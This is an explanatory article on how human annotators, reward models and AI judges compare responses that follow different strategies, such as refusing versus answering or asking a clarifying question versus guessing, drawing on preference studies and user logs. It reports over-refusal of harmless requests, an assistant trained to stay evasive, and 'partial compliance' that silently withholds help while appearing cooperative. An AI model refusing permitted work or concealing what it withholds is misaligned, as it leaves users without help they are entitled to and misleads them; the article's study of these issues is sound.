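# How annotators and reward models judge responses that pursue different strategies

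## What does it mean for two responses to follow different strategies, and how are they compared?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them to respond in ways people find useful and safe. For much of this second stage, a person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these comparisons as a training signal. The best-known form of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drew wide attention when ChatGPT was released in 2022. Developers and outside testers also use such comparisons to rank finished models.

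Comparing two responses is a familiar task when both attempt the same thing and one does it better. In many pairs, though, the responses follow different strategies. For example, one refuses and the other answers, or one asks what the user meant and the other guesses.

### Two example prompts

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), includes the fireworks prompt, in which a user asks what battery, wiring and current will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The material is common in fireworks, and the wording doesn't show whether the user is preparing a display, solving a physics exercise or planning to hurt someone. OpenAI's o3 model worked out the circuit and recommended components. The later GPT-5 declined to give specifications, pointed to safety standards for professional displays, and offered to draft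 a checklist of questions for a supplier.

Yuan and colleagues call requests like this "dual-use" because they have both legitimate and potentially harmful applications. Dual-use requests can also be about topics other than explosives. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote neutral-looking requests and paired each with two opposite motives. For instance, a request for classic jokes could come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wants material for offending a particular group.

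In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) asked several models in May 2024, "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema. Google's Gemini named Joe Burrow, a quarterback in the NFL, the American football league. Either model could have asked which sport the user meant, but neither did. Questions with more than one reading are common. Annotators for the AmbigQA dataset judged about 56% of a large collection of real Google searches to be ambiguous.

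### Strategy, quality and style

A *response strategy is* the way a response handles a request, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification, guessing or admitting ignorance. A *strategy pair* is two responses to the same prompt that follow different strategies. The o3 and GPT-5 responses to the fireworks prompt form a strategy pair. So do Gemini's answer about Joe Burrow and a response that asks which sport the user means.

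Other pairs differ only in quality. Claude 3 Sonnet, like GPT-4, took "football" to mean soccer, but it named Kylian Mbappé as the top earner. The two responses disagree about the facts, so anyone with reliable salary figures could say which is better. Not every difference in quality can be settled by checking facts. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Readers may never agree, but both poems attempt the same task.

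Pairs can also differ in style. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why annotators disagree, gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses a list of factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Other stylistic differences include layout, technical depth and literary flavour.

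In practice, responses that differ in strategy can also differ in length. GPT-4's answer to the football prompt is 104 words long, while a question about which sport the user means fits on one line. An annotator who likes thorough responses might prefer GPT-4's answer for its length without having a view on whether the model should have asked. Two responses can also both guess what the user means but guess differently, as GPT-4 and Gemini did. By the definition above, these share a strategy, but they resemble a pair with different strategies in that each carries out a task the other leaves undone.

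An answer with a heavy disclaimer is harder to classify. Suppose a response to the fireworks prompt opens with two paragraphs of warnings, urges the user to hire a professional, and then sets out the whole circuit. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models refuse, offers a workable rule. It classifies a response by what it delivers, whatever the response says about itself, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the content, or do the reverse. Under this rule, the response with the warnings is an answer, and the warnings are a matter of style. If the warnings displace some of the content, so that the user gets only part of the circuit, the response has moved towards a different strategy.

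The rule seems to work, at least for coarse categories. Two of the paper's authors independently sorted 100 responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and agreed on every one. They had helped write the coding instructions, so other readers might agree less often. The team then used a language model to code responses in bulk. It matched the human labels on 95 of the 100 responses for the three-way question, but only 83% of the time on the finer question of whether a non-compliant response offered a substantive alternative.

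### The main strategies

The table shows nine strategies applied to the two prompts. The five for risky requests follow Zheng and colleagues, who took three from earlier work and added partial compliance. Several of the others appear in *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), where the Allen Institute for AI argues that models should avoid answering directly in many situations unrelated to safety.

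| Strategy | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration | Fireworks: says only that it can't help |
| Refusal with reasons | Declines and explains why | Fireworks: declines because the figures could help someone build a weapon |
| Redirection | Declines the request itself and offers related help | Fireworks: gives no figures, but points to safety standards |
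| Partial compliance | Gives general information, withholds the specifics and does not say that it refuses | Fireworks: describes in broad terms how crews fire displays electrically |
| Full answer | Does everything the prompt asks | Fireworks: calculates the circuit and lists components |
| Clarifying question | Asks for missing information before answering | Football: asks whether the user means soccer or the NFL |
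| Answer covering several readings | Answers each plausible version of the question | Football: names the top earner in each sport |
| Guess | Picks one reading, or one uncertain answer, and presents it as the answer | Football: names Joe Burrow |
| Abstention | Declines because the model does not know | Football: says that it has no reliable current salary figures |

The list is not complete. Ai2 also describes requests that rest on a false premise, such as asking when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, where a good response corrects the mistake. A reader cannot always identify the strategy from the response alone. "Joe Burrow" is a guess in reply to the football prompt, but it would be a full answer if the user had just been discussing the NFL. Abstention and direct refusal can give the user equally little information and differ only in whether the model cannot answer or will not.

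Researchers' categories differ most for responses that fall between a refusal and a full answer. Yuan and colleagues trained models to choose among a direct answer, a refusal with redirection, and an intermediate "safe-completion" that stays general enough to comply with the safety rules. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) divide the intermediate responses into those that discuss the risky topic at a high level and those that recast the request as a safer task and help with that task concretely.

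When Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models on dual-use prompts, a language model grader rated many of the high-level responses unsafe, because even an abstract account can reveal a mechanism or a weak point. It rated responses that recast the request unsafe much less often. Two responses that look equally cautious can therefore differ in what they give a malicious user.

### How annotators compare two responses

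An *annotator* is a person whom a developer or researcher asks to compare or rate responses. Typically the annotator sees the conversation so far and two candidates for the model's next turn. Lambert describes several ways of recording the judgement:

- **Forced choice.** The annotator must favour one response. Some early projects used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B; because the number of points is even, there is no middle to choose.
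- **Choice with ties.** The annotator may also call the responses equal. Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, has a button for this.
- **Strength of preference.** The annotator says which response is better and by how much. For MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, four annotators judged each pair, could declare a tie, and otherwise marked their preference as slight or significant.
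- **Separate ratings.** The annotator scores each response individually. For HelpSteer2, another dataset, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then took the difference as the preference: a gap of one point counts as slight, and two or more as significant.

The rating format can affect the result. An annotator who considers o3's circuit a good answer and GPT-5's redirection a good refusal might give each a 4 when rating them separately, which is a tie. On the eight-point scale, the same annotator has to favor one response, so the dataset will contain a preference.

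Most of this detail is lost before training. According to Lambert, developers usually reduce each judgement to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response and drop the strength of the preference. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. A "chosen" response was only judged better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

When several people judge the same pair, developers commonly merge their labels by majority vote. Suppose that, for the fireworks prompt, three of four annotators slightly prefer the refusal and the fourth strongly prefers the answer. The merged label is "refusal chosen", as it would be if all four had strongly preferred the refusal. Developers can instead keep every annotator's label as a separate training example, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried both approaches. The public release of HelpSteer2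 left out examples on which annotators disagreed heavily.

### From labels to scores

A *reward model* is a model trained on these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. It is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers need one because annotators can judge only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model might produce. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares it to a voting rule that must score candidates who were not on the ballot.

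The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has an underlying strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths imperfectly. If response A has score rA and response B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If a refusal scores 2 and an answer scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that an annotator will prefer the refusal 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

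Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The scores therefore depend on how the data handles disagreement. If three of four annotators chose the refusal and all four labels stay in the data, the best fit for that pair alone is a probability of 75%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. If a majority vote has merged them into one label, no finite difference is the best fit, because widening the gap always brings the predicted probability closer to 100%. In a real reward model, the other training examples and the short training run limit this effect, but the merged label still pushes the predicted probability towards 100%.

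The reward model then shapes the language model through reinforcement learning. The language model responds to many prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. If refusals score higher than answers on prompts like the fireworks one, the model will learn to refuse them. Yuan and colleagues deliberately used this effect with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. Offering constructive alternatives can count as helpful. If a full answer scored 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, its reward would be 0. A redirection that scored 0.6 and 1 would get a reward of 0.6, so training would favour redirection.

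An *AI judge* is a language model that does the annotator's job without a separate scoring model. Its prompt contains instructions, the user's question and two responses, and its output is a verdict for A, for B or, in many versions, for a tie. Developers use these verdicts to test models and to produce training labels. Low cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert puts one human judgement at a dollar or more in 2026 and one AI judgement at less than a cent. Under a widely copied prompt from a test called MT-Bench, the judge chooses the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth. The prompt contains no guidance on when a model should refuse, or ask a question before answering.

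Human annotators may have such guidance, but the resulting label does not show how they applied it. Someone who chooses GPT-5's response to the fireworks prompt may believe that chatbots should never give out such figures, or may suspect this particular user. Another annotator may not object to answering but find o3's explanation hard to follow. All of them produce the same label, with GPT-5's response chosen and o3's rejected. Turning that label into a score also assumes that the two responses can be ranked or called equal, an assumption known as completeness. Dai and Fleisig explicitly make a similar assumption in their analysis, that "there is a reasonable and well-defined comparison across alternatives". This is easy to grant for two answers to the same factual question, but it is less clear what the label records when the two responses attempt different things.

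## How do people judge a refusal against an answer?

Users who see a refusal next to an answer rarely choose the refusal. Much of the evidence comes from Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), where visitors vote on responses to their own prompts. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from conversations with a single prompt, so each vote concerns one pair of responses.

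### Votes on Arena

To find refusals, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", then labelled 3,500 responses from the resulting pairs by hand. Pasch labelled a refusal ethical if the model declined because of safety, law or propriety, and technical if it declined because it lacked the information or the ability. A response that gave both reasons counted as ethical, and one that raised a concern but attempted the task anyway counted as a disclaimer. Pasch then trained a small language model on these labels and used it to classify every response in the dataset. Its labels matched the hand labels on 88% of the examples held back from training.

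These categories are broader than the nine strategies described earlier. The ethical refusals include redirections as well as flat refusals. Partial compliance, which contains no explicit refusal, would probably count as an ordinary response.

| Response type | Responses | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
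| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The last column matters most for pairs of responses that pursue different strategies, because it excludes comparisons between two refusals. An ethical refusal wins 8% of its comparisons overall, but only 4% of those against an ordinary response. Refusals still do worse when Pasch controls for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their responses. An ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by about 21.

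Ethical refusals do worse than technical ones, and Pasch suggests this is because they seem to judge the user, whereas a technical refusal only admits a limitation. This is plausible, but Arena voters don't give reasons. The two kinds of refusal may also face different competing answers. If someone asks for today's gold price and neither model has live data, a technical refusal competes with a guess. An ethical refusal more often competes with a response that does what the user wanted.

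### What softens the penalty

Voters judge refusals of sensitive requests somewhat less harshly. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as hate and violence, flagged 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% of the time on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the others. On prompts flagged as illicit, they won 15% of the time.

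Part of this difference may come from what the refusals were compared with, rather than from voters' attitudes. On the illicit prompts, 51% of comparisons involving a refusal ended in a tie, which suggests that the other model often refused too. A refusal is less likely to lose to another refusal than to an answer. The raw percentages don't separate this effect from a greater willingness to accept refusals.

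The 70% of prompts that the tool did not flag included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Much of the penalty therefore comes from refusing requests that many people would consider harmless, so the penalty is a poor guide to how voters would judge a refusal to help with a serious crime.

Wording also matters. Among ethical refusals, a one standard deviation increase in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, which is large when the average is 8%. The same increase in similarity to the prompt, a rough measure of whether the refusal engages with what the user asked, was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Longer refusals have room for reasons and alternatives, but Pasch did not measure these directly. Length made no clear difference to technical refusals.

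Explanations may also lose their effect with repetition. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 responses from a system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Some of the refusals explained that the system had found too little information, or that its information conflicted. These explanations raised satisfaction when the system refused occasionally but not when it refused often. All the refusals were technical, so the result may not apply to ethical ones.

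### Ratings of five strategies

Zheng and colleagues varied the kind of refusal people saw and their motive for asking, which let them measure effects that Arena votes cannot show. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each one eight prompts, four with a benign motive to adopt and four with a malicious one. Each participant saw four full answers, one direct refusal, one refusal with reasons, one redirection and one case of partial compliance. For some participants the system answered the benign requests and refused the malicious ones, and for others it did the reverse. Participants rated each response on its own, right after reading it, which produced 3,840 evaluations.

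The table gives the average difference from a full answer on a seven-point scale. Higher scores are better except for frustration.

| Strategy | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with reasons | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
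| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Participants preferred full answers on every measure. Of the four alternatives, they disliked partial compliance least, and it lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The low ratings for direct refusals agree with an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues. According to Li and colleagues' summary, people in that experiment found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative or redirecting ones. The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked the strategies quite differently from the way participants did.

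Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive had a negligible effect on these ratings. This is right on average, because two effects nearly cancel. When the motive was malicious, participants judged refusals less harshly and rated full answers slightly lower. Adding up the coefficients of the paper's more detailed statistical model shows that participants considered a direct refusal about 3.1 points less appropriate than a full answer when the motive was benign, and about 1.7 points less appropriate when it was malicious. Even when the motive was malicious, the full answer scored higher than every form of refusal for both ethical appropriateness and satisfaction.

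A direct refusal lowers satisfaction by about 3.9 points when the motive is benign and 3.0 when it is malicious. These estimates include a separate penalty in the statistical model for every refusal of a benign request. The paper suggests that people in the malicious role reacted more negatively to refusals, but that reading relies on only some of the coefficients and leaves out this penalty.

The preference for answering malicious users does not show that people would want a chatbot to give a working firing circuit to someone who had announced a plan to hurt people. The researchers deliberately chose neutral prompts and screened the responses to make sure none contained harmful content. One prompt asks how vaccines work, and in the malicious version the user is writing a speech against them. Another asks about the benefits of a balanced diet, and the malicious user is advertising a fad diet.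 Refusing such questions would look odd to almost anyone, and an accurate explanation of vaccines does little for the speech. The participants were also playing a role, and the researchers could not check how consistently they kept to it.

### Does the liking for partial compliance count?

Partial compliance did well in this study, but part of its appeal may be that users don't notice they aren't getting a full answer. These responses were meant to appear cooperative while being deliberately vague or incomplete, an effect Zheng and colleagues call an "illusion of compliance". The illusion seems to have worked, since participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reasons.

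A rating is usually evidence of how well a response served someone because the person knows what they received. They may not know this when a model withholds help without saying so. Suppose a user asks how to recover deleted messages from a relative's phone and gets only general remarks about backups, although the model could have described a method that works. A user who takes this for the model's best answer may stop looking, while one who receives an open refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. If the user would be annoyed to learn what had happened, their original rating is weak evidence that the response was good for them.

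In defense of partial compliance, general information can be useful in itself, and people often soften a refusal in conversation by being vague, which few would regard as serious deception. The participants also noticed that they had received less than they asked for, since they rated the chatbot's compliance 1.3 points lower for partial compliance than for a full answer. They rated it 4.2 points lower for a direct refusal.

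The study can't show how much people's liking for partial compliance depends on concealment, because partial compliance differed from the other refusals both in giving information about the topic and in not saying that it was holding anything back. A cleaner test would show people the same general information with and without a sentence explaining that the model has left out the specifics. If the ratings stayed about the same, the information would explain why people liked these responses, and developers could disclose the omission without making the responses less popular.

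OpenAI's safe-completions are close to withholding information openly, since GPT-5 told the user in the fireworks example that it was leaving out the details. Yuan and colleagues report that both automated graders and human reviewers found models trained this way more helpful than models trained to refuse. That is encouraging, but they didn't compare these models with one that withheld information silently.

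### What users do after a refusal

People may complain about refusals in a survey but keep using the product. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) instead used logs of real conversations with 15 models to measure whether users sent another message after the model's first response.

People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so simply comparing refused and answered conversations would be misleading. For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked.

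The adjustment relies on the randomness in how language models produce text, which means the same model can refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. In the log for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, an identical request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* appears ten times. The model refused it nine times and answered it once. Since the wording was the same, chance largely decided which conversation got the answer, much as in a randomized experiment.

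Kireyev used this variation in two ways. One was to match refused conversations with answered ones that began with nearly identical prompts and had similar scores from a moderation tool. The main estimate keeps all the conversations with some sign of risk. It predicts from each prompt how likely the model was to refuse and how likely the user was to continue in either case, and then corrects those predictions against what happened. The quantity it estimates is

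effect = E[Y(refusal) − Y(no refusal) | the model refused]

where Y is 1 if the user sends another message and 0 if not. An effect of −0.10 would mean that, among the conversations the model refused, refusal made continuing 10 percentage points less likely.

Four of the models appear in two sets of conversations, making 19 cases, of which 13 had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It was 13 points for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, where roughly 36% to 41% of users continued when the model did not refuse.

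The other six cases showed no distinguishable effect, but the estimates differ in precision. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so any effect is probably tiny. For GPT-4o mini on risky prompts, it runs from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss could be substantial. The effect also depends on the users as well as the model. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample of risky prompts.

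Users who continue after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. Of the non-empty messages they sent, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% used tactics to get around the model's restrictions. After other responses, only 6.5% of messages used such tactics. In the one case where refusals seemed to increase continuation, many users sent empty messages, which made the model try again and often produce the content it had just refused. Kireyev therefore regards the measured losses as a lower bound on the loss of satisfied use.

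The method assumes that the prompt's content and risk score capture everything that affects both refusal and continuation, which nobody can fully verify. It also measures only the next message, not whether people later abandon the service. The logs come from free research sites whose users include many enthusiasts and testers.

These modest losses are compatible with the 4% win rate on Arena, where voters see the refusal beside another model's response that does the task. A user in an ordinary chat sees only the refusal, and may have other questions for the same model.

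Some users will take a refused request to another model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) studied this in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, using Arena data and a discrete-choice model. Such models assume that people choose the option they value most, which lets researchers infer what people value from many choices. The Bradley-Terry model is a simple example. Kireyev and Vitorino's model covers both the decision to send a risky prompt and the choice between models that might refuse it.

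They found that proprietary models give better responses but refuse more often than open-source ones, which lets weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, proprietary models might gain an even larger share of the market. A single refusal may send the user to a different model without preventing the answer, so its benefit depends partly on whether other models would answer.

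### The people who don't vote

All these measures reflect the point of view of the person who made the request. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. If one model explains how and another refuses, the user can vote for the explanation, but the neighbour has no vote. Even if the user's preference is sincere and well informed, the refusal may be the better response once the neighbour's interests count. Collecting more votes from users wouldn't correct this, because the people who could be harmed still wouldn't be asked.

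Pasch and Kireyev measure only the drawbacks of refusing, and neither concludes that models should refuse less. Pasch takes no position on how often models should refuse, and Kireyev describes the loss of users as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of refusing harmful requests.

Third parties don't always benefit from a refusal. One prompt in Zheng and colleagues' study is a question about how to prevent network intrusions. If the person asking is responsible for a company's security, a refusal could leave customers' data less safe. When a user asks for a joke or a way to cheat in a video game, there may be no third party with much at stake, so the user's vote may be a reasonable guide. The vote becomes a worse guide as the possible harm to others grows, and developers most want models to refuse when that harm is large.

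Asking people with relevant expertise doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between two answers and also rated each on several safety criteria. Depending on the criterion, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one in 39% to 46% of votes. Most of these appear to be ties. On harmlessness, for example, the clinicians chose an answer they had rated strictly worse in only 4% of votes. Still, a large share of their preferences didn't show which answer they considered safer. An overall choice can therefore leave out a concern that the same person expresses when asked about it directly, although the study did not specifically compare refusals with answers.

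### Annotators who follow instructions

When developers ask paid annotators to consider other people's interests, the results can be very different from Arena's. In earlier work that Bai and colleagues describe, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful responses and choose the less harmful of two candidates. The crowdworkers rewarded evasiveness. The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

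For the later study, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues say that this instruction reduced the difference in harmlessness scores between two of their models, one trained only to be helpful and the other to be both helpful and harmless.

The crowdworkers' preference for evasion and the 4% win rate on Arena come from different questions about different prompts. The crowdworkers chose the less harmful response to a provocation and had no personal need for the answer, while Arena visitors chose whichever response they preferred to a prompt of their own. Neither study had both groups judge the same pairs, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the instructions.

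Paid annotators also don't automatically agree on what their instructions require. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, researchers employed 70 full-time crowdworkers and at first had them judge safety and rank responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness in one pass. The research and annotation teams disagreed about what counted as a harmless response to a harmful prompt, and much of the ranking data from the first two weeks was unusable. Over two months, the project's agreement rate rose from 60–70% to around 90%. Some of that rise may reflect better judgement, but annotators can also come to agree by learning to apply the same rule, whether or not they would choose the same response for themselves.

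## How do people judge a clarifying question or an "I don't know" against a guess?

An annotator can usually see everything a refusal gives the user, but most of the value of a clarifying question comes later, in the answer that the user's reply makes possible. An annotator comparing "Do you mean soccer or the NFL?" with "Joe Burrow" sees a response that has not yet told the user anything next to a finished answer.

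Zhang and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 and Gemini the football prompt, suspect that chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions because people in standard annotation rank candidates for the next turn only. This may lead them to prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a question that leaves the request unanswered. The team did not collect human votes to test this explanation. The same problem arises with an AI judge that sees only the first response.

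### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a prompt has two readings, and 60% of the people who send it mean the first. A right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0. Being asked a clarifying question takes the user time and effort, which subtracts 0.1. The model always answers correctly once it knows what the user means.

| | Guess the first reading | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Users who mean the first reading (60%) | 1 | 0.9 |
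| Users who mean the second reading (40%) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Asking is better on average by 0.3. Suppose that annotators are split between the two readings in the same proportions, and that each votes for the response that would serve them better. The 60% who mean the first reading vote for the guess, because the question would only delay them. The other 40% vote for the question. The majority label therefore goes to the guess, even though asking is better on average.

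These annotators have perfect foresight, so showing them the rest of the conversation would not change the result. The problem is that all votes count equally, even though a vote for the guess saves someone 0.1 and a vote for the question saves someone 0.9. Keeping every vote instead of merging them doesn't help either, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to a 60–40 split would still score the guess about 0.4 higher.

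More generally, let p be the share of users who hold the most common reading and c the cost of being asked. Guessing that reading is worth p on average and asking is worth 1 − c, so asking is better when

c < 1 − p

A majority votes for the guess whenever p is above one half. The majority and the average therefore disagree when

1/2 < p < 1 − c

With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, this covers every prompt that between 50% and 90% of users interpret the same way. Above 90%, the question would help too few users to justify bothering the rest, and both standards favour the guess.

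The example is more realistic if a wrong answer can do harm worth L, as well as failing to help. Asking is then better when c < (1 − p)(1 + L). Suppose 95% of users share a reading and c = 0.1. Asking isn't worthwhile if errors are harmless, because the right-hand side is 0.05, but it is if L = 3, because the right-hand side is then 0.2.

The model may also answer incorrectly even when it has the right reading. If it succeeds with probability a on either reading and errors are harmless, asking gains only a(1 − p). In the 60–40 example, a model that is right 20% of the time would gain 0.08 from asking, which is less than the penalty for asking.

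Judging responses by their average benefit is a choice. It allows a large gain for a minority of users to outweigh a small delay for the majority, which seems reasonable for a chatbot that serves both groups.

### Judging after the conversation continues

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns*, Zhang and colleagues propose judging responses after the conversation has continued. Annotators see a query with several candidate responses, some clarifying questions and some direct answers. They reply to each question based on what they mean by the query, read the model's final answer, and judge whether it is the one they wanted. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

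The experiments used simulated annotators. The team took Google searches for which human annotators had recorded the acceptable answers, and created one simulated user per answer. A language model wrote each user's reply to a clarifying question. For every search, the team generated six clarifying questions and one direct answer, then ranked all seven responses by the share of simulated users who ended up with the answer they expected.

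In the 60–40 example, this procedure ranks the question first because it averages over users, and the question satisfies all of them while the guess satisfies 60%. If each user voted separately and ties went to the guess, the guess would win by 60 to 40. The procedure uses the penalty for asking only to break ties, so it would also favour a question when 95% of users share a reading, even though subtracting a penalty of 0.1 would make the guess better.

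The team trained three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 1,960 searches. The scores below measure how well a system's answers matched those the simulated users expected, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
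| Always asks, trained on final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, trained on final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The two systems that always ask differ only in how the team labelled their training pairs. For one, the team used an ordinary reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single responses. Judging by final answers instead raised the score by 4 to 6 points, which is good evidence that the later turns contain information the first response lacks. However, each training pair compared one question with another, so the gain shows that the method selects better questions but doesn't show that it can determine whether to ask.

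Only the last system was trained on pairs that compared a clarifying question with an answer, and its results are weaker. It scored 1 to 4 points higher than the same system without preference training, and it asked a question on roughly 60% of searches. With Llama 2, its decisions to ask matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked equally often at random. It was better at recognising searches it could safely answer directly, at 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random choice. The model seems to have learned something about when a question would help it, but little about which searches people find ambiguous.

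The simulation may also overstate the benefit of clarifying questions. Even on searches with a single correct answer, Llama 2 scored 38.3 when it always asked a clarifying question and 25.4 when it answered directly. The simulated user knows the expected answer. The team discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies can still include hints that a real person who doesn't know the answer could not give.

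The study covers only short factual answers and allows one clarifying question per conversation. It also leaves out responses that cover several readings of a prompt, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a subject for later work. For the football prompt, naming the top earner in each sport would serve both groups without making anyone wait.

### Learning when to ask

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes several later projects that develop the idea of crediting a question for what follows it. CollabLLM (2025) rewards a response according to its effects on simulated later turns. ACT (2025) trains on pairs that contrast asking with answering, using conversations in which only some turns need a question. Deng and colleagues (2026) reward a question according to how far the exchange moves the system's beliefs towards the user's actual goal.

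Khebour and Krishnaswamy built a test from shopping conversations in which a customer refers to an item, as in "What size is that jacket?" The model gets a list of the items the customer might mean. It can name one, or ask about an attribute such as price or position. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two equally likely jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question that separates them and then answering correctly scores 0.9.

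An untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its average reward was 0.486, below the 0.584 that a policy of never asking would have earned.

The first percentage shows that the model rarely asked for clarification, not that it asked at the wrong times. The prompt told the model that it was a shopping assistant, but not that it had to identify an item or that it could ask questions. Most of the questions it did ask were offers, such as to add something to the cart, and only a handful asked which item the customer meant.

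Training largely solved the problem in this setting. A version of the model trained to imitate an ideal questioner asked on every ambiguous episode and on no others, and scored 0.938. But this setting is easier than open conversation, where a model has to notice the alternative readings itself. Here, an unambiguous episode lists only one item, so the model can tell from the length of the list whether to ask, and the scripted customer always replies accurately.

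Even a model that can recognise an ambiguous question may not ask for clarification. According to *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), Su and Cardie found that models often recognise a question as ambiguous when asked directly whether it is, but simply answer it in ordinary use.

Tang and colleagues also argue that the right response depends on how many valid answers the model knows. It should abstain if it knows none, answer if it knows one, and ask a clarifying question if it knows several. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. The question is ambiguous, but a model that knows only the 2016 cast has one answer to give, so under their rule it should answer.

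Their method estimates what a model knows by having it list possible answers and write a more specific question for each. The model then answers those questions afresh, and the method keeps the listed answers that the model reliably gives again. In most of the settings they tested, this method was better at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining than prompting the model to decide. However, a model can reliably repeat a mistake, so consistency doesn't prove that it knows the answer.

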